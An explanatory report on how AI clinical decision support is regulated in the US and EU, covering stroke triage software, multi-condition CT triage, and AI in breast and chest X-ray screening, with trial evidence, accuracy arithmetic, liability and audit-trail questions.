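# AI in clinical decision support: regulatory clearance, clinician responsibility and audit trails

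## What clinical decision support is and how it is regulated

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. It includes older tools, such as warnings that two prescribed drugs interact, as well as current AI, such as a neural network that looks for bleeding on a brain scan. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some of this software as medical devices. Most of the AI products it has allowed onto the market do one narrow task, usually on one kind of medical image. Clinicians still make diagnoses and treatment decisions, under separate rules and authorities.

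A head scan shows how software and doctors divide the work. A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and the emergency doctor orders a CT scan. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, which forwards a copy to triage software. Triage software moves urgent cases forward or alerts a specialist, but does not give a diagnosis. In this case, it computes a score for bleeding inside the skull and, if the score passes a set threshold, moves the scan up the radiologist's list. The software changes only the reading order. The radiologist examines the images, decides whether there is a bleed and writes a report. The emergency doctor considers the report along with everything else known about the patient, such as a worsening headache or the use of blood thinners. The doctor then decides, with the patient's consent and perhaps a neurosurgeon's advice, whether to operate,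 observe or send the patient home.

If triage software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and the radiologist still reads it. Under the federal rule for this software, published in the Federal Register in January 2020, ordinary care remains "the default option for all cases". The patient should therefore lose only the earlier reading that a flagged scan gets. That holds only if the radiologist does not assume that an unflagged scan is normal. The obvious risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

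### Intended use

The FDA's review depends on a product's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product does and for which patients and users. Two products with nearly the same code can need different evidence because their makers state different uses. The divisions are finest in radiology, where an FDA notice about an industry petition names four types of software: one draws attention to suspicious areas of an image, one helps diagnose lesions that may be cancer, one does both, and one does triage. The agency will not treat these as interchangeable. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, testing whether software finds a lesion takes different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion the radiologist has already identified.

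A bounded tool is authorized for a stated task, type of input, patient group and user, like the triage software in the example. An autonomous tool produces results that people use without a clinician first interpreting the same data. A product can be both. For example, a test that checks photographs of the retina for a single disease may not need a doctor to look at the photographs, but it isn't authorized to detect any other disease.

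### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices so far have been Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a device.

Class II products usually reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker picks a product already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it in intended use, technology and tested performance. If the FDA agrees, it issues an order that "clears" the device for sale. The predicate may date from before May 28, 1976, but FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* also allows a predicate that itself came through a 510(k). Clearance can therefore depend on a chain of comparisons, each between a product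 and an earlier one.

If a device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo authorization. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, general controls (duties on every device maker, such as reporting injuries), plus special controls for the new device type if needed, must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A successful request creates a new category, and later makers can use the first product as their predicate. For triage software, for example, special controls require makers to describe the algorithm's inputs and outputs in detail and explain how the algorithm affects clinical practice.

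High-risk devices need premarket approval, as FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains. The maker must supply clinical evidence for the device itself, and similarity to an older product is not enough. FDA can change the risk class of a device type. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved software that points out possible abnormalities on mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays from Class III to Class II, so products that had needed premarket approval could then be cleared through the 510(k) process.

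### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices authorized for sale. It was last updated on September 4, 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the device center's announcements. That version has 1,614 entries. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular care, the second-largest category. Of all the entries, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The common phrase "FDA-approved AI" is strictly correct only for those 21, or about one entry in 77. According to Mesko, none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model.

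The proportions have hardly changed as the total has grown. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) reports that the July 2025 version had 1,247 entries, 77% of them in radiology and 96% cleared by 510(k).

Published totals through the end of 2025 differ slightly. A widely repeated figure is 1,451 devices. The September 2026 version of the list contains 1,433 decisions for that period, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A team led by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani counted 1,430, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* on the trade news site AuntMinnie. The team also found that 502 of the 740 companies on the list had only one device.

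The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications, and it adds some devices long after the decision. The agency warns on its page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive, so 1,614 is probably an undercount of authorizations. The figure also doesn't measure how many tools are in daily use, since a company can hold a clearance for a product that few hospitals bought.

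### CE marking in Europe

The European Union has no central agency that clears devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker puts the CE mark on the product and declares that it meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements. For anything above the lowest risk class, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an independent organization, often a private company such as TÜV SÜD, that a national authority has designated to audit makers and examine their technical files, including the clinical evaluation. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. Once the product carries the mark, the maker can sell it across the Union.

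The EU regulation as adopted puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa at least, and higher where a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Most tools like the head-scan program therefore need to be assessed by a notified body. The maker must show that the product conforms to the regulation, whereas a US maker using the 510(k) route must show that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally marketed. US clearance and a CE mark for the same product are separate findings, and the intended uses they cover can differ.

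### What a clearance establishes

A clearance means that FDA reviewers examined the maker's evidence for the stated use, including whether the studies suited that use, and found the device substantially equivalent to its predicate. This review is more than a formality. In an April 2026 letter that Carey describes, the FDA looked back at several years of clearances under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every submission on hold at some point, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of these submissions came from companies that already sold a similar product.

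In the letter, the FDA denied a petition from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt the four radiology types from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Under the proposal, manufacturers would have judged for themselves how risky a device was and what monitoring it needed after release. The FDA answered that a clearance applies to one device and does not show that the company is proficient in the processes its next device would need. The agency's log lists another notice on such an exemption, dated September 16, 2026, so the question may still be open.

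Performance here usually means accuracy, measured by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so neither number means much alone.

How far a radiologist should trust a flag depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the program's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 head scans, of which 50 show a bleed. It flags 45 of the 50, and also 95 of the 950 clean scans, so about a third of its 140 flags are real. At a hospital where only 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the same program flags 9 real cases and 99 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. The software and its clearance are the same at both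 hospitals, but radiologists at the second may well learn to ignore the program.

Local conditions can also change a device's accuracy, such as different scanners, older patients, or alerts sent to a phone that nobody carries at night. A premarket review cannot check these conditions at every site. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to oversee performance after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

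Few makers have had to show that their devices benefit patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, matched devices authorized up to December 5, 2025 against a trial registry and the medical literature. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls patients and follows them over time. Three had been studied for outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for three quarters of the devices, but just 0.3% of its tools had registered trials, a co-author said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

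A search like this will miss trials that were never registered or that did not name the product, and a program that only measures the volume of a heart chamber hardly needs a mortality trial. Even if the search missed nine in ten outcome studies, though, the true figure would still be only about 30 devices, or 2%. For nearly all of these products, then, the benefit to patients is inferred from the tool's accuracy, on the assumption that faster or more accurate reading improves their outcomes. That inference may often be sound, but the clearance does not test it.

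One argument for lighter review is that the radiologist can catch errors. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that users would readily notice changes affecting safety by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed because, in breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and for an individual patient the error may become clear only after a misdiagnosis. The agency was defending its own review, but its point about biopsies holds regardless. It is also a problem for bounded tools in general, since their limits assume a clinician who can overrule them.

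### Products and practice

The FDA regulates the products companies sell, but it does not license doctors or supervise how they treat patients. The federal device statute leaves practitioners free to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. States license doctors and can discipline them, and hospitals decide who may work there and which software to install. The European device regulation also leaves the delivery of care to national law.

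If a radiologist in the example skipped scans that the software had not flagged, that would be far outside the software's intended use, but the FDA would have no direct authority over the radiologist. It could act against the maker if the maker had promoted the practice. Otherwise, the hospital, the state medical board or, after an injury, a court would deal with the matter.

A patient injured in a single event may bring a malpractice claim, a product liability claim or both. Malpractice is a clinician's failure to meet the standard of care that injures a patient. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. The FDA's triage rule uses the same phrase more loosely, to mean the ordinary way of working without the software. Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility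 for injury caused by a defect in a product's design, in the making of a particular unit, or in the instructions and warnings. Design and warnings matter most for software because every copy is alike. How courts divide fault between the clinician and the maker is a separate problem.

Either claim depends on being able to find out what happened. An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records that lets someone later reconstruct what a system received and produced, and what people did next. For the patient with the head injury, it would have to identify the images the software received and the model version, meaning the exact release and its settings, such as the threshold. It would also need the score, the time of any alert, the time when the radiologist opened the scan, the report, and the emergency doctor's orders. These records tend to be spread across several places, including the vendor's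 logs, the image archive and the patient's health record. Nobody can rerun the case if the vendor didn't keep the model version, and without a record of whether the radiologist saw the flag, nobody can tell whether the software influenced the reading.

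## Stroke triage software: alerting specialists without making the diagnosis

The FDA's triage category began with ContaCT, a stroke program from Viz.ai that received De Novo authorization on February 13, 2018. Viz.ai later renamed it Viz LVO, according to a clearance record on Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA device documents.

A large-vessel occlusion (LVO) is a blockage in one of the main arteries that supply the brain. It is a common cause of ischemic stroke, in which brain tissue dies for lack of blood. A specialist can often remove the clot through a catheter, in a procedure called thrombectomy. The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, cites an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life on average.

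Ordinarily, some of those minutes pass after the scan, while a radiologist reads the images, recognizes the blockage and calls a neurovascular specialist, such as a vascular neurologist or a doctor who performs thrombectomies. ContaCT alerts that specialist without waiting for the radiologist.

### From scan to alert

The software analyzes CT angiograms, which are CT scans taken after an injection of dye that makes the arteries visible. The hospital's system automatically sends a copy of each scan to a server, where the software first rejects scans it cannot use, such as those with missing slices, no visible dye, or metal clips in the brain. It then removes the skull from the image, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. A clot stops the dye, so a short length may indicate one. If the length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the software sends an alert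 to the specialist's phone, with a link to a compressed preview of the scan. The specialist still has to review the images on a clinical workstation, as the FDA stressed when it announced the authorization.

If the software does not flag a scan, it sends no alert, and the scan waits for its usual reading. The specialist therefore can't tell whether the software found no sign of a blockage, rejected the scan or failed to run.

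### The evidence behind the authorization

Viz.ai tested the software on 300 stored scans from two US sites, about half of them with an occlusion. Neuroradiologists decided which scans showed one, and an additional neuroradiologist settled disagreements. Measured against their decisions, the software's sensitivity was 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and its specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). The test left out scans with technical faults, so these figures apply only to usable images. Viz.ai did not compare doctors' readings with and without the software, on the grounds that the software had no diagnostic output beyond the alert.

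The company also compared how long it took to notify a specialist. ContaCT took an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan. The ordinary route took an average of 58.7 minutes, based on when radiologists recorded telling a specialist. ContaCT was faster in 42 of 44 cases, by as much as 206 minutes, and at worst was about 13 minutes slower.

Those 44 cases are a small and selected group. Only 85 of the 300 radiology reports gave the time a specialist was notified, and 44 of those concerned occlusions that the software had also found. The comparison therefore leaves out every stroke the software missed. The FDA acknowledged a possible bias but considered the 51-minute difference too large for bias to explain. That is a fair judgment about whether the software was faster, but the size of the advantage is less certain. The missing times also matter for any later audit, because the reports did not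 show when a specialist was notified for two thirds of the roughly 130 occlusions the software correctly flagged.

### The category and its special controls

The authorization created a new device type, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", under federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) limits what this software may do. The software may notify a designated list of clinicians that urgent images are ready for review. It may not mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove a scan from the reading queue.

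Some of the special controls require makers to specify their tests in advance and show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review. The test set must contain enough cases to estimate accuracy in each important subgroup, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment. Makers must also report the software's standalone accuracy and document its possible hazards.

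Other controls require the label to describe the patients, the users and their training, the compatible scanners, the test results and the situations in which the software may fail. ContaCT's label limits its use to patients older than 22 who have had a stroke assessment and a CT angiogram of the head and neck.

The FDA identified five risks:

- The software misses an urgent case, which delays care.
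- Flagged scans push other patients' scans back.
- A hospital uses the software on the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners.
- The software fails and gives late, wrong or no results.
- Clinicians use its output to make a diagnosis.

The agency listed the same two safeguards for all five, testing and labeling. Testing can measure how often the software misses an occlusion, but it can do much less to stop a doctor from treating the alert as a diagnosis. The safeguard against that is mostly an instruction in the manual. The special controls don't require makers to show that patients recover better, or to log alerts once hospitals start using the software.

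A later product in the category, StrokeSENS LVO, had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 87.4% on 400 scans, according to Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*. Those figures are close to ContaCT's, although the two companies tested their software on different scans.

### How triage differs from detection and diagnosis

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) lists the regulations and usual abbreviations for the FDA's four types of radiology software. In these abbreviations, CAD means computer-aided detection or diagnosis.

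| Type | Regulation | What the software gives the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | 21 CFR 892.2080 | Notice that a scan may need urgent review |
| Detection (CADe) | 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks on areas that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | 21 CFR 892.2060 | An assessment of a lesion, such as how likely it is to be cancer |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | 21 CFR 892.2090 | Both a location and an assessment |

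If a chest scan shows a small nodule, triage software can only move the scan up the queue or alert someone to it. Detection software can circle the nodule, and diagnostic software can score how suspicious it looks. Even with diagnostic software, the doctor formally makes the decision. The rule for such software in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, leaves diagnosis and patient management to "the clinical user". The types differ in how much of the reasoning the software does for the doctor. Under the FDA product code for triage software, the doctor receives only the triage or notification from the image analysis.

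ContaCT's intended use describes a "notification-only" tool that works in parallel with the ordinary reading. Its findings are "not for diagnostic use beyond notification", a restriction that also covers the compressed preview on the phone. Nobody should rely on the software "to make or confirm diagnosis". The notified clinician is responsible for viewing the full images on a diagnostic viewer, evaluating the patient and talking to the treating physician before making any decision about care.

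The word "confirm" means that a radiologist who is unsure about a faint narrowing in an artery must not treat the alert as a second opinion, or its absence as support for a normal reading. The wording also assigns responsibility. If a specialist ordered a thrombectomy after seeing only the phone preview, Viz.ai could point out that its label prohibits this. A court might still ask whether the product's design encouraged the mistake.

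### An example with 1,000 scans

Suppose a group of hospitals runs 1,000 CT angiograms, 100 of which show an occlusion, through software with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%. These numbers are invented, but the sensitivity and specificity are close to the results of Viz.ai's test.

| | Occlusion | No occlusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 88 | 90 | 178 |
| No alert | 12 | 810 | 822 |
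| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Just under half of the alerts are correct, compared with about nine in ten in Viz.ai's test, where half of the scans showed an occlusion. Even after several false alarms, the specialist has to review the next scan just as carefully. The FDA considered false alerts a minor drawback because specialists can dismiss them quickly.

The software leaves 822 scans in the ordinary queue, including 12 with occlusions it missed. The radiologist must read these scans as carefully as before, even though only about 1.5% of them show an occlusion, compared with 10% of all scans.

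The invented rate of one in ten is realistic. In *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT*, a study of Viz LVO in a hospital network in 2019 and 2020, 190 of 1,822 scans showed an occlusion. Specificity was 91.1%. Sensitivity was 93.8% for occlusions at the end of the internal carotid artery or in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. Including occlusions in the next segment, M2, lowered sensitivity to 74.6%, which means the software missed about 36 of 142. Neither sensitivity figure includes the other 48 occlusions, which were in other places.

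Doctors treat M2 blockages, which accounted for 51 of the 243 thrombectomy patients in a Houston trial. A doctor who assumes the software checks for every treatable clot could be badly wrong, so users need to know which arteries a product covers.

### Treatment times and patient outcomes

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports the Houston trial, which tested whether earlier alerts led to earlier treatment. The researchers switched on Viz.ai's software at four stroke centers one after another between January 2021 and February 2022, in random order except that the main academic hospital went last. This stepped-wedge design helps separate the effect of the software from improvements that hospitals were making anyway, because some hospitals are still working without it while others have started.

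The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes, and also adjusting for the passage of time hardly changed it. This is much smaller than the 51-minute reduction in the FDA's review, which covered only the time taken to notify the specialist. After notification, a team still has to assemble and prepare the patient, and these were major stroke centers that already had teams and procedures for this.

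Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues found no difference in how many patients regained functional independence. Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%) in an unadjusted comparison. By the estimate in the FDA's summary, 11 minutes is worth about 47 days of healthy life per patient, which seems too small a benefit to explain mortality falling by more than half. The later patients also had slightly less brain damage on their first scans, and the mix of hospitals had changed. The drop in deaths is probably due more to differences between the two groups than to the software.

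The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it cannot show how many strokes the software missed or what happened to those patients. The hospitals received group messaging and a phone-based image viewer along with the alerts, so some of the 11 minutes may have come from doctors being able to discuss a patient in one place.

The start was staggered partly because the hospitals did not want to withhold the software for long. It already had FDA authorization, and Medicare had granted an additional payment for this kind of software in 2021, before the trial had results.

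The trial excluded patients transferred from hospitals that do not perform thrombectomies, a group that might gain more from an early alert. A before-and-after study of 262 patients by Field and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, found that transfers became 37 minutes faster and treatment began 15 minutes sooner after arrival. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reported faster treatment, comparing 84 patients before the software with 138 after it. One of its authors works for Viz.ai. Hospitals are always trying to shorten these times, so gains found in before-and-after studies may have other causes. Still, the results agree with the trial's. The software probably speeds up treatment by some minutes, but none of these studies has shown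 that patients recover better because of it.

### One product, many conditions

ContaCT looks for one condition, but some recent triage products look for many. On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared software from the Israeli company Aidoc that flags 11 conditions on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, injuries to the spleen and liver, and pelvic fractures. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, the company now offers triage for 14 conditions in a single workflow.

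The predicate was an earlier Aidoc product that flagged only tears in the wall of the aorta. Both products adapt a foundation model, a large model trained for general use and then tuned for particular tasks. Both are locked, so the algorithm doesn't keep learning from the scans it processes. The clearance documents in Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* treat the difference in conditions as minor, because each condition is urgent and the output is still a notification.

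Aidoc had to test each condition separately. It used 1,769 scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each condition, about half of them positive. Sensitivity ranged from 94% for obstructive kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity was at least 95.7% for every condition. Alerts took 45 seconds on average. The separate testing fits the FDA's later reply to Harrison.ai's petition. Carey reported that the agency argued the data and expertise behind one triage use may not apply to another.

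Small error rates add up when a product checks for 11 conditions at once. If the errors were independent, nearly a quarter of scans with none of the conditions would be wrongly flagged for at least one. The real share is probably lower, because the same difficult scans are likely to cause several errors, but it will be higher than the share for any single condition.

Aidoc's flags also contain more information than ContaCT's. A ContaCT alert prompts a specialist to look for one kind of blockage. Aidoc's product names the suspected condition, one of 11 it covers, and selects an image slice as a preview. It doesn't mark the image, and each preview carries a warning that it is for prioritization only. Still, a flag for appendicitis with a chosen slice is quite close to a suggested diagnosis. The product meets the terms of the triage category, but it is closer to detection than ContaCT was.

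The intended users of Aidoc's product are less clearly defined than those of ContaCT. ContaCT's label names neurovascular specialists or people with similar training, whereas Aidoc's product is for "hospital networks and appropriately trained medical specialists". The American College of Radiology has complained that such vague descriptions do not distinguish the physicians who interpret images from other staff who handle the software.

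Other companies are taking the same approach. In September 2026, a2z Radiology AI received clearance for software that triages 10 findings on abdominal and pelvic CT scans (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Two months later it had clearance for another product, which triages nine findings, including bowel perforation and large aortic aneurysms (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

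### When no alert arrives

In authorizing ContaCT, the FDA reasoned that if the software misses an occlusion, the patient is no worse off than under ordinary care. That reasoning fails if doctors take the lack of an alert as reassurance and read the scan less carefully or delay calling a specialist.

In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that reports from real-world use suggested some providers might not know what the software was for. It reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show an occlusion, that the software cannot rule one out, and that misuse could lead to injury or death. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal said that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure.

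Defenders of the software reply that a radiologist reads every scan anyway and that most patients with an occlusion gain time. In the 1,000-scan example, if each of the 88 patients with a correct alert is treated 11 minutes sooner, the 12 missed patients would each have to wait about 80 minutes longer to cancel the total gain. A slightly slower reading would not cause that long a delay, but a radiologist who overlooks the clot could delay treatment by far more than 80 minutes. The argument therefore holds only if radiologists find the missed occlusions about as reliably as they did before.

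That is easier to ensure with some products than with others. ContaCT alerts a specialist, and the radiologist need not know whether it did. Lunit's chest X-ray triage software, described in another clearance record on Innolitics, flags scans in the radiologist's worklist, so the radiologist can see which scans have no flag. When software checks for many conditions, the lack of a flag covers only the conditions on its list, though it may seem to cover the whole abdomen. Bowel perforation, for example, is not among the 11 conditions in Aidoc's January clearance.

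A hospital could check for the problem by measuring how quickly and how often its radiologists find occlusions that the software did not flag, then comparing the results with their record before the software was installed. It would need to log every scan, including those that produced no alert, and record why there was no alert. The log would also need to identify the threshold in use, because Aidoc's clearance lists four additional operating points, which are alternative settings for when the software flags a scan.

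## AI in breast and chest screening: from second reader to ruling out disease

Stroke triage software affects how soon a doctor looks at a scan. In breast screening, AI can also determine how many doctors read each mammogram. In September 2026, a German company announced a CE certificate for software that reports some normal mammograms without any radiologist involved.

### Double reading

Most European screening programs have two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), because each finds some cancers that the other misses. In Germany, if either reader sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the program recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

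Nearly all of this work concerns healthy women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study's results for about 462,000 women in the German program. Of every 1,000 women screened, radiologists recalled about 42, took biopsies from about 10 and found cancer in about 6.

AI can enter this process at several points:

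- As a marker, it points out suspicious areas to the radiologists, who still read every scan.
- As a sorter, it scores each scan, and the score decides whether one radiologist reads it or two.
- As a replacement for one reader, it works alongside a single radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, this pairing found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women.
- As a filter, it reports the scans that it classes as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest.

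ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Scans that the AI scored highly went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared them. This may find more cancers, but it does not reduce the radiologists' reading workload.

If the software misses a cancer, two radiologists can still find it when AI only marks suspicious areas, and one can when AI has assigned the scan to a single reader or replaced a reader. When AI filters out scans, no radiologist reads them, so a missed cancer goes undetected until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

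### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomized trial, tested using AI both to sort scans and to mark suspicious areas on them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software, Transpara 1.7, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists also saw the software's marks.

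The first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a 29% increase with AI, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

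Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening does not detect but doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women respectively.

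The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly met this criterion. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%, but ecancer, a cancer news site, described the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

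The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These differences favor AI, but the researchers reported them descriptively and did not test them for statistical significance.

In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, whether found at screening or in the interval between screenings, that screening found. It rose mostly because radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have grown and been found at a later screening, when treatment is harder. Others might never have caused problems, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

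The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection should find such cancers, but slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm can look the same. Results from later screening rounds would help distinguish the two.

MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist using this software can replace two on lower-risk scans. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial is not evidence for leaving scans unread. It also tested only one version of the software. In a later comparison on stored scans, Transpara 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. The newer version seems better at flagging cancers for double reading, but no better at flagging those that radiologists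 tend to miss.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM covered four times as many women as MASAI but did not assign them to groups at random. For each scan, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites chose either their usual viewing software or a viewer with AI made by the Berlin company Vara. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

The viewer tagged the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the scan without help, and a "safety net" warning with a suggested location appeared only if the radiologist had judged it unsuspicious.

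After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The results depend heavily on that adjustment. Radiologists could see the normal tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged scans quickly in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, which moved likely cancers into the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The adjustment also reversed the result for recalls, whose unadjusted rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without (38.4).

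Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, ran several checks that support the adjusted figures. They corrected for which radiologists read the scan and how the software had tagged it. But such a correction works only for factors the researchers have identified, while random assignment, as in MASAI, also tends to balance unidentified ones.

PRAIM did not report interval cancers either, so it cannot show whether the extra detections spared women a later diagnosis. This omission matters more in PRAIM than in MASAI. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive.

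### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Radiologists in PRAIM also read the scans that the software tagged as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of skipping them. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, with cancer detection still 16.7% above the control group. The program would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679, that radiologists in the AI group found despite a normal tag. The researchers could not count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

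Vara's new CE certificate allows hospitals to let its software report the examinations it classes as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). The certificate, in the second-highest European risk class (IIb), covers only organized population screening, so the software may not do this for women who have symptoms. Vara gives much of the credit to a safety layer around the model. Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) identifies this layer as ATMON.

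Constantin notes that Vara's headline study tested a different mode from the one the certificate covers. PRAIM supports the autonomous mode only through the calculation above, which assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. They might not, because removing the easy scans leaves a higher share of cancers, which could make radiologists more alert or more inclined to recall patients.

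### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays had an autonomous product four years earlier, in March 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced a class IIb certificate for ChestLink. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* examined ChestLink soon afterwards. If ChestLink classifies an X-ray with enough confidence as showing nothing a doctor would need to act on, it generates the report and no radiologist reads the image. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, so ChestLink never reports an abnormality on its own.

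Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for limiting autonomous reporting to normal X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings, and they know the patient's history, whereas the software has only the image.

The company also recommends deploying ChestLink in three stages. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays to see how many it could report. The software then writes preliminary reports for staff to check, and in the final stage it reports alone. Sectra's marketplace listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, limits the product to adults and recommends it for departments already using the supervised version. In 2022, Hardian Health, a consultancy, could not find out from public documents whether the certificate covered emergency patients as well as outpatients.

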